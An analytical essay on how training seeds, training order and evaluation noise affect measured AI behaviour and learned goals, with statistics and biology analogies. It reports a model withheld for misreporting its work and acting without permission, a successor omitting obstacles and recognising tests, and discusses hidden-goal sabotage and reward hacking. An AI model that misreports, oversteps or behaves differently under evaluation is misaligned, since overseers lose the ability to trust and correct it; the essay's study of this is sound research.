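*What Broke &amp; Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons about reinforcement learning, argues that a single run can't support a claim of a two-point gain in accuracy because variation between seeds dominates a gain of that size. Whether that is true depends on how much runs vary in a given setup. If the standard deviation is 0.5 points per run, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 0.7 points, so a two-point gain would stand out. If it is 1.08 points per run, the difference has a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, and the gain could easily be noise.

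Scores may also be steadier than the behavior behind them. For one of the 32-billion-parameter model recipes in *Correctness vs Efficiency*, the score was 61.7 ± 0.5 percent, while the share of failures caused by exceeding time or memory limits was 17.3 ± 1.3 percent. Another recipe had almost the same score, 61.6 percent, but consistently fewer of those failures, a difference that the score alone would not reveal.

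Inefficient code isn't a goal, and none of these experiments put a model in a situation where two candidate goals would lead to different actions. The repeated *SimHack* runs came closer to testing misconduct, and in those runs, when hacking took over was hard to predict from one group to another. Three seeds are also too few to reveal an outcome as rare as the one-of-a-kind maze agents. The fourth premise is plausible for average performance, but the evidence doesn't settle whether it holds for learned goals.

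### Three meanings of "stable"

People who call a model's behaviour stable may mean that models trained the same way from different random seeds behave alike, that successive versions or different laboratories' models behave alike, or that one finished model gives the same answer each time. Evidence for one kind of stability doesn't establish another.

Let r be the recipe and s the seed, and let q(r, s) be the probability that the resulting model takes some harmful action when it faces a given task. Y is 1 if it takes the action on a particular attempt and 0 otherwise. If recipes and seeds are drawn independently, the variance of Y has three parts:

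Var(Y) = E[q(1 − q)] + E[Var(q | r)] + Var(E[q | r])

Variation in behavior comes from repeated attempts by one model, different seeds within a training recipe, and differences between recipes. We can compare three situations in which the harmful action occurs in half of all attempts overall.

| Situation | One model, 100 attempts | 10 seeds of one recipe, one attempt each | 10 recipes, one seed and one attempt each |
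|---|---|---|---|
| Every model takes the action half the time | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |
| Half the seeds of each recipe always take it, the others never | All the same | Mixed | Mixed |
| Half the recipes always lead to it, the others never | All the same | All the same | Mixed |

If a developer tests one model 100 times and gets 100 harmless results, they still can't tell whether a model trained from another seed would be harmful. Testing models from ten seeds once each may give mixed results, but the developer then can't tell whether the models differ from each other or each behaves inconsistently. Even if all ten models give the same result, the developer doesn't know what another laboratory would get.

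The sizes of these parts also vary independently in real measurements. *Does Scaling Reinforcement Learning Really Require More Training?* (2026) reports that one finished model, over four rounds of evaluation, scored 54.17 ± 6.40 percent on a set of competition math problems but 92.40 ± 0.58 percent on a broader test. The paper states that these figures do not measure variation between training runs. Kirouane and Petrocheilos measured that variation with a fixed benchmark and a model that always gave its most probable answer, and found it about twice as large as the sampling error that researchers usually report.

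The word "seed" also causes confusion. A training seed controls randomness in how a model is trained, but the seeds in the tool-calling tests controlled evaluation runs of models that were already trained. In a table, results "over ten seeds" could come from ten training runs or ten evaluation runs.

Hebbar and Hubinger think alignment is probably more sensitive than capabilities to changes in the training procedure, so matching benchmark scores would not show that two laboratories' models have the same goals.

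### Consistent and random errors

The fullest recent treatment of repeated answers comes from Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They ask whether capable AI systems will fail by consistently pursuing a wrong goal or by acting so erratically that their actions serve no goal. To measure this, they split a model's error on a task into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the consistent part of the error, such as always choosing the same wrong option. Variance is the part that changes from one attempt to the next. Their main measure, error-incoherence, is the share of the error that comes from variance. It ranges from 0, when all of the error is consistent, to 1, when all of it comes from variance.

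In classical statistics, the variance in this formula usually comes from retraining a model with new seeds or data. Hägele and colleagues instead kept each model fixed and generally collected at least 30 answers to each question. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on software repairs and on questions about science, general knowledge and safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more incoherent their errors became.

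The effect of scale varied. As the Qwen3 models grew to 32 billion parameters, their errors became more consistent on easy questions but less consistent on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, small networks learned to imitate an optimizer, a procedure that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the size of these networks increased, their bias fell faster than their variance, which suggests that they learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it steadily over many steps.

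Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced systems are likely to fail inconsistently on complex tasks. This weakens the case that a frontier model would reliably pursue one hidden objective, but their measure doesn't rule out that a goal causes the inconsistency. Suppose a model fails a software test with probability q. Its expected squared error is q, which is the sum of a bias term q² and a variance term q(1 − q), so its error-incoherence, the variance's share of the error, is 1 − q. A model that sabotaged one attempt in ten because of a hidden goal would have an error-incoherence of 0.9 on that test, the same as a model that failed one attempt in ten by accident.

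Their results also don't show whether separate training runs agree. One seed might produce a model that always chooses wrong option A, and another a model that always chooses wrong option B. Each would have an error-incoherence of zero, but the two would never agree. Two models could also be very erratic and still have identical tendencies. Averaging many answers from one model reduces the variance but not the bias, so it can't correct a consistent fault that came from an unlucky seed or a bad training recipe.

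### A model that OpenAI shelved

Frontier developers publish comparisons between versions, but a recent case shows how little an outsider can infer from them about seeds. The Wall Street Journal reported on September 28, 2026 that OpenAI was scrapping the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). In the Journal's article, which also appeared in Mint as *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, says the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It wasn't always honest with users about what it had or hadn't done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

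In the notation of *The Free-Recipe Limit*, the difference between the two versions on a test of deception is

Y(new) − Y(old) = [μ(new) − μ(old)] + [ε(new) − ε(old)]

The first bracket is the effect of changing the recipe, and the second is the effect of chance. One run of each version gives only their sum. Suppose a test showed deception rising from 4 to 6 percent (invented figures). If the standard deviation between runs were 0.3 points, the rise would be nearly five times the typical chance difference. If the standard deviation were 1.5 points, the rise would be smaller than the typical chance difference. Mint's article mentions no repeated run of either model, so readers can't tell which case applies.

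The training recipe could plausibly explain this. Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness" when a task runs into obstacles, and GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on laziness. Training that rewards persistence could well produce a model that oversteps. But an unlucky reinforcement learning run or a tendency acquired in pretraining could produce the same behavior.

OpenAI's response doesn't settle the matter either. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that the company will look for the root cause, keep the same base model for later versions of GPT-6, and use reinforcement learning that rewards the correct behaviour. This plan would make sense if OpenAI blamed the later stages of training, if the fault came from pretraining but looked correctable, or if OpenAI didn't yet know the cause.

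GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's summary of its test results, which says the new model was similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. Reporting faults in two successive models might point to a common cause, but the versions may share a base model and much of their training recipe, so they aren't independent samples. The descriptions of the two faults also may not refer to the same test. OpenAI found more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra recognized when it was being evaluated, which weakens any comparison based on tests because a model that recognizes a test may behave differently in ordinary use.

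Ramanauskas and Şimşek caution, based on their maze agents, that an explanation of a model's behavior may be true of one checkpoint but fail if the developer retrains the model with another seed. The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra was reasonable whichever explanation of its fault is right, but predicting whether the next model will have the same fault requires knowing the right one.

### Every run could learn the same wrong goal

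Suppose all four optimistic premises hold, and every run of a frontier recipe learns the same objective. That objective could still be the wrong one. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into two parts:

bias = bias from missing the training objective + bias from a wrong training objective

The first kind of bias is the gap between the model's average behaviour and what training rewarded, and the second is the gap between that reward and what the developers intended. Hägele and colleagues believe the second kind was negligible in their own tasks. Where the objective is badly specified, they worry that greater capability will shrink both the variance and the first kind of bias, until the wrong objective accounts for most of the remaining error. They measure variance within one model, but the same reasoning applies across seeds, because runs that all get closer to the same flawed objective also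 get closer to each other.

Training can produce the same wrong goal across seeds even when the reward is correct. In CoinRun, agents were rewarded for reaching the coin, as intended, but consistently learned to run to the right instead. When two seeds produce different goals, at least one goal must be wrong, and the difference can alert a developer to the problem. If ten runs had all learned to go right, there would be no difference to notice.

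## What experiment would separate chance from training history?

An experiment that separates chance from training history has to vary both. It would train models on the same material in several orders, repeat each order with several seeds, and test every model in situations where the candidate goals lead to different actions. Lu and colleagues trained on the same text in two orders, but varied the seed only in the later stages. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) used separate seeds for the initial weights and the data order and analysed them as two factors, but its orders were random shuffles, not curricula.

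### Four orders and five seeds

Trying the full design in the simplified maze of Ramanauskas and Şimşek would take little compute. Suppose agents learn to reach a yellow line. In nine-tenths of the training levels, the line is in the top right corner, so "reach the line" and "go to the corner" earn the same reward. In the other tenth, the line is somewhere else. Every agent trains on the same levels, but these informative levels come first, in the middle, last, or spread evenly throughout. Five agents train under each order.

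In the original study, the seed also determined the training levels. In the new study, the experimenters would fix the levels in advance, so that the seed controls only the initial weights, the shuffling within each stage and the agent's random actions. They should also keep the learning rate constant. If it fell during training, the levels that came last would have less influence simply because the weight updates were smaller.

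Each finished agent then faces 1,000 unseen mazes with the line away from the corner. The experimenters record how often it reaches the corner first, and how many steps it takes, since an agent that wanders aimlessly isn't pursuing either goal. Here are some invented results for 20 competent agents:

| When the informative levels come | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Seed 4 | Seed 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
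| First | 62% | 48% | 71% | 55% | 64% | 60% |
| Middle | 41% | 58% | 50% | 44% | 57% | 50% |
| Last | 22% | 31% | 15% | 27% | 5% | 20% |
| Spread evenly | 33% | 24% | 39% | 18% | 36% | 30% |

The analysis treats the result for order i and seed j as

Yᵢⱼ = μ + aᵢ + bᵢⱼ

where μ is the overall average, aᵢ is the effect of the order, with variance σ²_order, and bᵢⱼ is the effect of chance in that run, with variance σ²_seed. This is the same split as the earlier variance decomposition, but now the experiment supplies data for both parts.

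The within-order mean square measures how far runs fall from the average for their own order. The squared distances add up to 1,270. Each of the four orders has five runs and one average, which leaves 4 × (5 − 1) = 16 degrees of freedom:

MS_within = 1,270 / 16 ≈ 79.4

This estimates σ²_seed. The between-order mean square measures how far the four averages fall from the overall average of 40:

MS_between = 5 × (20² + 10² + 20² + 10²) / (4 − 1) ≈ 1,667

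Even if order had no effect, the four averages would differ a little by chance. An average of five runs has a variance of σ²_order + σ²_seed/5 around μ. Multiplying by five shows what the between-order mean square estimates:

E[MS_between] = σ²_seed + 5σ²_order

Subtracting the seed variance and dividing by five recovers the order component:

σ²_order ≈ (1,667 − 79.4) / 5 ≈ 317.5

The standard deviation is therefore about 17.8 percentage points between orders and 8.9 between seeds. The ratio of the two mean squares is 21. If order had no effect, the ratio would usually be near 1 and would exceed 3.24 only 5 percent of the time.

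*Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* lists the assumptions behind this kind of test: independent runs, roughly equal variance in each group, and normally distributed results. Unequal variances matter less when the groups are the same size. Results for learned goals could easily fail to be normally distributed, because agents might cluster near 0 and 100 percent. In that case, the experimenters could randomly reassign the 20 results to the four orders many times and see how often the averages differ at least as much as the real ones do.

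The figure of 17.8 points describes only these four orders, which the experimenters chose because they were so different, so it doesn't estimate the variation among orders that developers would normally use. The averages are more useful for a practical decision. Each has a standard error of about 4 points, so the 40-point gap between putting the informative levels first and putting them last is far larger than chance would explain.

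In a fully crossed design, the same five seeds appear under every order, so the runs in each column of the table share their initial weights. If some initial weights favoured the corner under every order, the analysis would need a separate term for them. But *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* found that slightly changing one weight was enough to change a run's outcome, and a new curriculum is a much larger change. Sharing a seed may therefore do little to make runs comparable. For experiments with more factors or unequal groups, *DECoVaC* (2019) proposes fitting a linear mixed model to the results of re-seeded runs. This is a more general version of the same calculation.

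At the maze study's 40 minutes of graphics-processor (GPU) time per run, the 20 runs would take 800 minutes, or about 13 GPU-hours.

### Adding forks and a common final stage

The table would show that order matters, but not when each agent's preference becomes fixed. To find out when, the experimenters could save checkpoints at 10, 25, 50 and 75 percent of training, then repeat the rest of training from each one with fresh randomness and the same remaining curriculum. The four extra continuations would take 0.9 + 0.75 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 2.4 full runs per agent, or 32 GPU-hours for all 20.

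If Y₁ and Y₂ are the results of the original run and its fork, then half the average of (Y₁ − Y₂)² estimates the variance that chance adds after the checkpoint. The share already settled by that point is

1 − (variance between forks) / σ²_seed

Suppose the variance between forks were 60 at the first-quarter checkpoint and 12 at the halfway point. The share settled would rise from 24 percent to 85 percent, so most of the differences between seeds would have become fixed in the second quarter of training. The earlier forked-run experiments made the same measurement for loss valleys instead of a goal.

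The experimenters could also give all 20 agents the same final stage, in which the informative levels are spread evenly. They would need to recalculate the order component at several points during this stage, because a difference that is still fading can look permanent in a single test. The early order would have had only a temporary effect if the order component fell to zero, and a lasting one if it levelled off above zero. A final stage half as long as the original training would add 6.7 GPU-hours.

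### The precedent in evolutionary biology

Evolutionary biologists have worked on a similar problem since 1989, when the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould asked whether life would turn out the same if one could "replay the tape". In *Replaying Life's Tape*, Beatty (2006) separates two claims in Gould's work. Unpredictability means that evolution can lead from the same starting point to different outcomes, and causal dependence means that the outcome depends on the starting point. Beatty illustrates the absence of causal dependence with a marble at the bottom of a bowl. It could have rolled there from anywhere inside the rim, so its position carries no trace of its past. Whales, by contrast, have no legs, like fish, but still have rudimentary pelvises from their four-legged ancestors.

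In the maze experiment, the spread between seeds trained in the same order measures unpredictability, and the differences between orders measure causal dependence. Evolution can have both properties, but one doesn't imply the other. Losos and colleagues began a study of Caribbean lizards by stating that unique past events strongly influence later evolution, and that repeating an evolutionary event would therefore produce radically different outcomes. Beatty points out that this doesn't follow if the repeats begin from identical conditions, and Losos confirmed to him that he had meant different starting conditions. Similarly, variance between seeds doesn't by itself show that the curriculum influenced the outcome.

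*Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount, Lenski and Losos, 2018) reviews 51 laboratory studies. In 35 of them, identical populations evolved under identical conditions, which resembles changing only the seed. The best-known example began in 1988 with 12 populations of the bacterium *E. coli*, all founded from a single clone and kept on a limited supply of glucose. After more than 65,000 generations, most of the populations had very similar fitness in that environment, but their fitness varied considerably in other environments. Similarly, BERT models trained from different seeds performed alike on ordinary questions but not on the HANS test set.

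Travisano and colleagues used these populations in 1995 to separate adaptation, chance and history. They took a clone from each of the 12 populations after 2,000 generations on glucose, founded three new populations from each clone, and let all 36 evolve for 1,000 generations on maltose, another sugar. The design separates the three influences as follows:

- Adaptation appears as a change in the average fitness of all 36 populations.
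- Chance appears as differences between populations founded from the same clone.
- History appears as differences between the 12 groups, beyond those that chance would produce.

The variance calculation is the same as for the maze, but with three populations per group instead of five runs per order. The clones differed greatly in their initial fitness on maltose, but their descendants rapidly converged, and in this respect they behaved like Beatty's marble.

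The match with training order is imperfect because all 12 populations had spent their first 2,000 generations in the same environment. Their histories differed by chance, like those of pretraining runs with different seeds. Blount and colleagues also describe experiments that are closer to the maze experiment, in which populations first evolve in different environments and then move to a shared one. From both kinds of experiment, they conclude that populations are less likely to converge the longer they have been apart and the more their earlier environments differed.

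Fitness is also the trait most likely to converge, because natural selection acts on it directly. Blount and colleagues report that populations differ more in particular traits and genes than in overall fitness. A common final stage could likewise equalize the agents' rewards but leave their goals different, so the test must measure the goals themselves.

The same bacteria provide a precedent for forking from checkpoints. After more than 31,000 generations, one of the 12 populations evolved the ability to grow on citrate in the presence of oxygen. Either this took a single, extremely rare mutation that could have happened at any time in any population, or earlier mutations had made the ability possible. The researchers couldn't tell which from the finished populations, but they had frozen samples every 500 generations. Blount and others revived clones from 16 points in the population's history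 and replayed its evolution thousands of times. The ability evolved again only in populations restarted from generation 20,000 or later, which suggests that an enabling mutation had occurred by then. That mutation arose by chance, and later generations inherited it as part of their history.

The effects of history can be hard to predict. Smith, Smith and colleagues found in *Fitness of evolving bacterial populations is contingent on deep and shallow history* that both distant ancestry and recent adaptation affected bacterial fitness, but only recent history produced predictable patterns. Likewise, a large order component in the maze would show that the four orders have different effects, but it wouldn't be enough to predict the effect of a fifth.

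### How many runs are needed?

The answer depends on whether the experimenters want to compare averages, measure the seed variance or find rare outcomes. For comparing two orders, a standard approximation gives the number of runs per order needed for an 80 percent chance of detecting a true gap δ at the 5 percent significance level:

n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ²_seed / δ²

With the seed variance in the table, detecting a 10-point gap would take about 13 runs per order. Five runs per order could reliably detect a gap of about 16 points, though slightly less reliably than the formula suggests, because the formula assumes that the experimenters already know the seed variance.

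Measuring the seed variance itself takes more runs. If results are normally distributed, the 95 percent interval for the true standard deviation runs from

s × √((n − 1)/χ²₀.₉₇₅) to s × √((n − 1)/χ²₀.₀₂₅)

where s is the standard deviation of n runs and the χ² values come from a chi-squared distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom.

| Runs | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52 times the estimate | 6.3 times |
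| 5 | 0.60 times | 2.87 times |
| 10 | 0.69 times | 1.83 times |
| 20 | 0.76 times | 1.46 times |
| 100 | 0.88 times | 1.16 times |

A standard deviation of 1 point estimated from three seeds is compatible with a true value anywhere from about half a point to more than 6 points. The crossed design estimates the spread more precisely than five runs alone because it pools the spread within each of the four orders. If that spread is the same under every order, pooling gives 16 degrees of freedom and narrows the interval to between 0.74 and 1.52 times the estimate.

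Rare outcomes are much more expensive to study. If an outcome has probability p in each run, the chance that n runs all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent gives the highest rate still compatible with seeing no cases, at 95 percent confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a hundred runs produce no cases, the rate could therefore still be as high as about 3 percent. The approximation is slightly too high for small n. For 20 runs it gives 15 percent, and the exact limit is 14 percent. In the crossed design, 20 runs without a case support the 14 percent limit only if the rate is the same under every order. Each order has just five runs, so the rate for any single order could be as high as 45 percent.

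The same equation gives the number of runs needed to see a known rare outcome at least once. For an outcome with a true rate of 1 in 512, a 95 percent chance takes

ln(0.05) / ln(511/512) ≈ 1,533 runs

These runs would take about 1,020 GPU-hours at 40 GPU-minutes each. In the original maze, where a run took 40 GPU-hours, they would take one GPU about seven years. A second batch of 512 agents would have only a 63 percent chance of including such an agent.

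Among 512 agents, only the one with seed 439 strongly preferred the white gem. That single case leaves the true rate of such agents uncertain, with a 95 percent interval from about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 92. A crossed design with five seeds can detect a curriculum that changes what most agents do, but it would almost certainly miss an agent this rare.

### Noise in the measurement

A model's sampled answers vary from one attempt to the next, and an automated judge, usually another language model, may score the same answer differently each time. Both kinds of noise inflate the apparent seed variance. If the noise is independent of the seed, the variances add:

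variance of measured scores = σ²_seed + σ²_noise

To estimate the noise, an experimenter can repeat the whole evaluation on each finished model, with newly sampled answers and new judgements. The variance between repeats estimates σ²_noise, and subtracting it from the observed variance across seeds leaves the seed variance. For example, if scores have a standard deviation of 6 points across seeds and 4 points across repeats of one model, the corrected standard deviation is √(36 − 16) ≈ 4.5 points. If each model's score is an average of R evaluations, the experimenter should subtract σ²_noise/R instead.

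This correction can remove all the apparent variation. In *Sparse concept attribution for histomorphological hypothesis generation from whole-slide classifiers* (2026), a language model described a tissue-image model's findings, and an automated judge scored the descriptions. The scores had a standard deviation of 0.08 across training seeds, but 0.09 when the experimenters froze one model and repeated the writing and judging 20 times. Subtracting the second variance from the first gives a negative number, so these scores provide no evidence that the training seed made a difference.

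*Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) reports a similar problem with competition maths. Repeated evaluations of a fixed model had standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.8 points on a set of 83 problems and 0.7 to 1.2 points on a set of 30. The standard deviation across three training runs was about as large, at 0.3 points.

Whether to collect more answers or more judgements depends on which is noisier. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) tested three commercial models and found that sampling new answers caused 1.6 to 3.1 times as much variance as repeating the judging. It therefore recommends spending any extra budget on answers. It used a panel of three judges, so the ratio might differ with a single judge.

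Kirouane and Petrocheilos avoided noise from sampling answers by always taking the model's most probable answer, but this can exaggerate small differences. Suppose two models each choose between a harmful action and one alternative, and the first has a 49 percent chance of choosing the harmful action while the second has a 51 percent chance. If we always take the most probable answer, the first never chooses the harmful action and the second always does.

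Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, applied the full calculation to reinforcement learning. The study trained two kinds of agent to find a red ball in a small grid world, with 30 seeds each, and evaluated every saved checkpoint three more times with the weights fixed. For a test on a fixed set of maps, the variance of one seed's score is

V = σ²_seed + σ²_seed×map / n_maps + σ²_noise / (n_maps × n_repeats)

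The middle term covers seeds that do unusually well or badly on particular maps. Adding maps shrinks the last two terms, and adding repeats shrinks only the last. Neither reduces the first, so no amount of testing can replace more seeds.

The number of runs needed also depended on the measure. With the share of maps solved at the end of training, about ten pairs of runs would detect a 10-point gap between the two kinds of agent. Researchers often report instead whether an agent "acquired" the task, which here generally meant solving at least 75 percent of maps on two consecutive checks. With that measure, detecting the same gap would take about a hundred pairs. An agent near the threshold can pass or fail by luck, and evaluation noise caused 76 percent of the variance in the result. In the maze experiment, it would therefore be better to analyse the share of mazes in which each agent reaches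 the corner first than to label each agent a "corner" or "line" agent.

Repeating an evaluation on the same questions measures the noise from sampling answers, but not the noise from the choice of questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates the two. A seed may score well because the test happens to contain questions that suit it, and it will do so again each time the test is repeated. To check for this, an experimenter can split the questions into two random halves. If the noise in the two halves is independent, the covariance across seeds between scores on each half estimates the true seed variance.

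*On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* tried such a split with 60,000 fully trained image classifiers. The quarter of classifiers that scored best on one half of the test images beat the average by only 0.02 percentage points on the other half. The variance in accuracy on the full test set was about 20 times the estimated true variance. The paper found much larger real differences when the test images came from a different distribution than the training images. Tests of learned goals are off-distribution by design, so real differences between seeds are more plausible in those tests. A split test can show whether they exist.

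Another shortcut is to estimate noise from one run's last few checkpoints. *Signal and Noise* (2025) proposes this because training large models repeatedly costs too much. It also suggests averaging scores over the final checkpoints when comparing seeds, to smooth out short-term fluctuations. But fluctuations over time within a single run don't measure how much separate runs differ.

In the crossed design, independent measurement noise inflates the seed component but not the order component. It adds the same amount to both mean squares, so it cancels when the experimenter subtracts one from the other to find the order component. The experimenter can remove it from the seed component using repeated evaluations. The noise also makes forks look less alike, since even two tests of the same finished agent would give slightly different scores.

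The noise doesn't cancel if it differs systematically between training orders. Suppose an experimenter evaluates all the models trained in one order on Monday and all those trained in another on Friday, and the company that provides the judge updates it in between. The change in the judge would look like an effect of training order. The experimenter can prevent this by evaluating the models in a random sequence with one fixed version of the judge.
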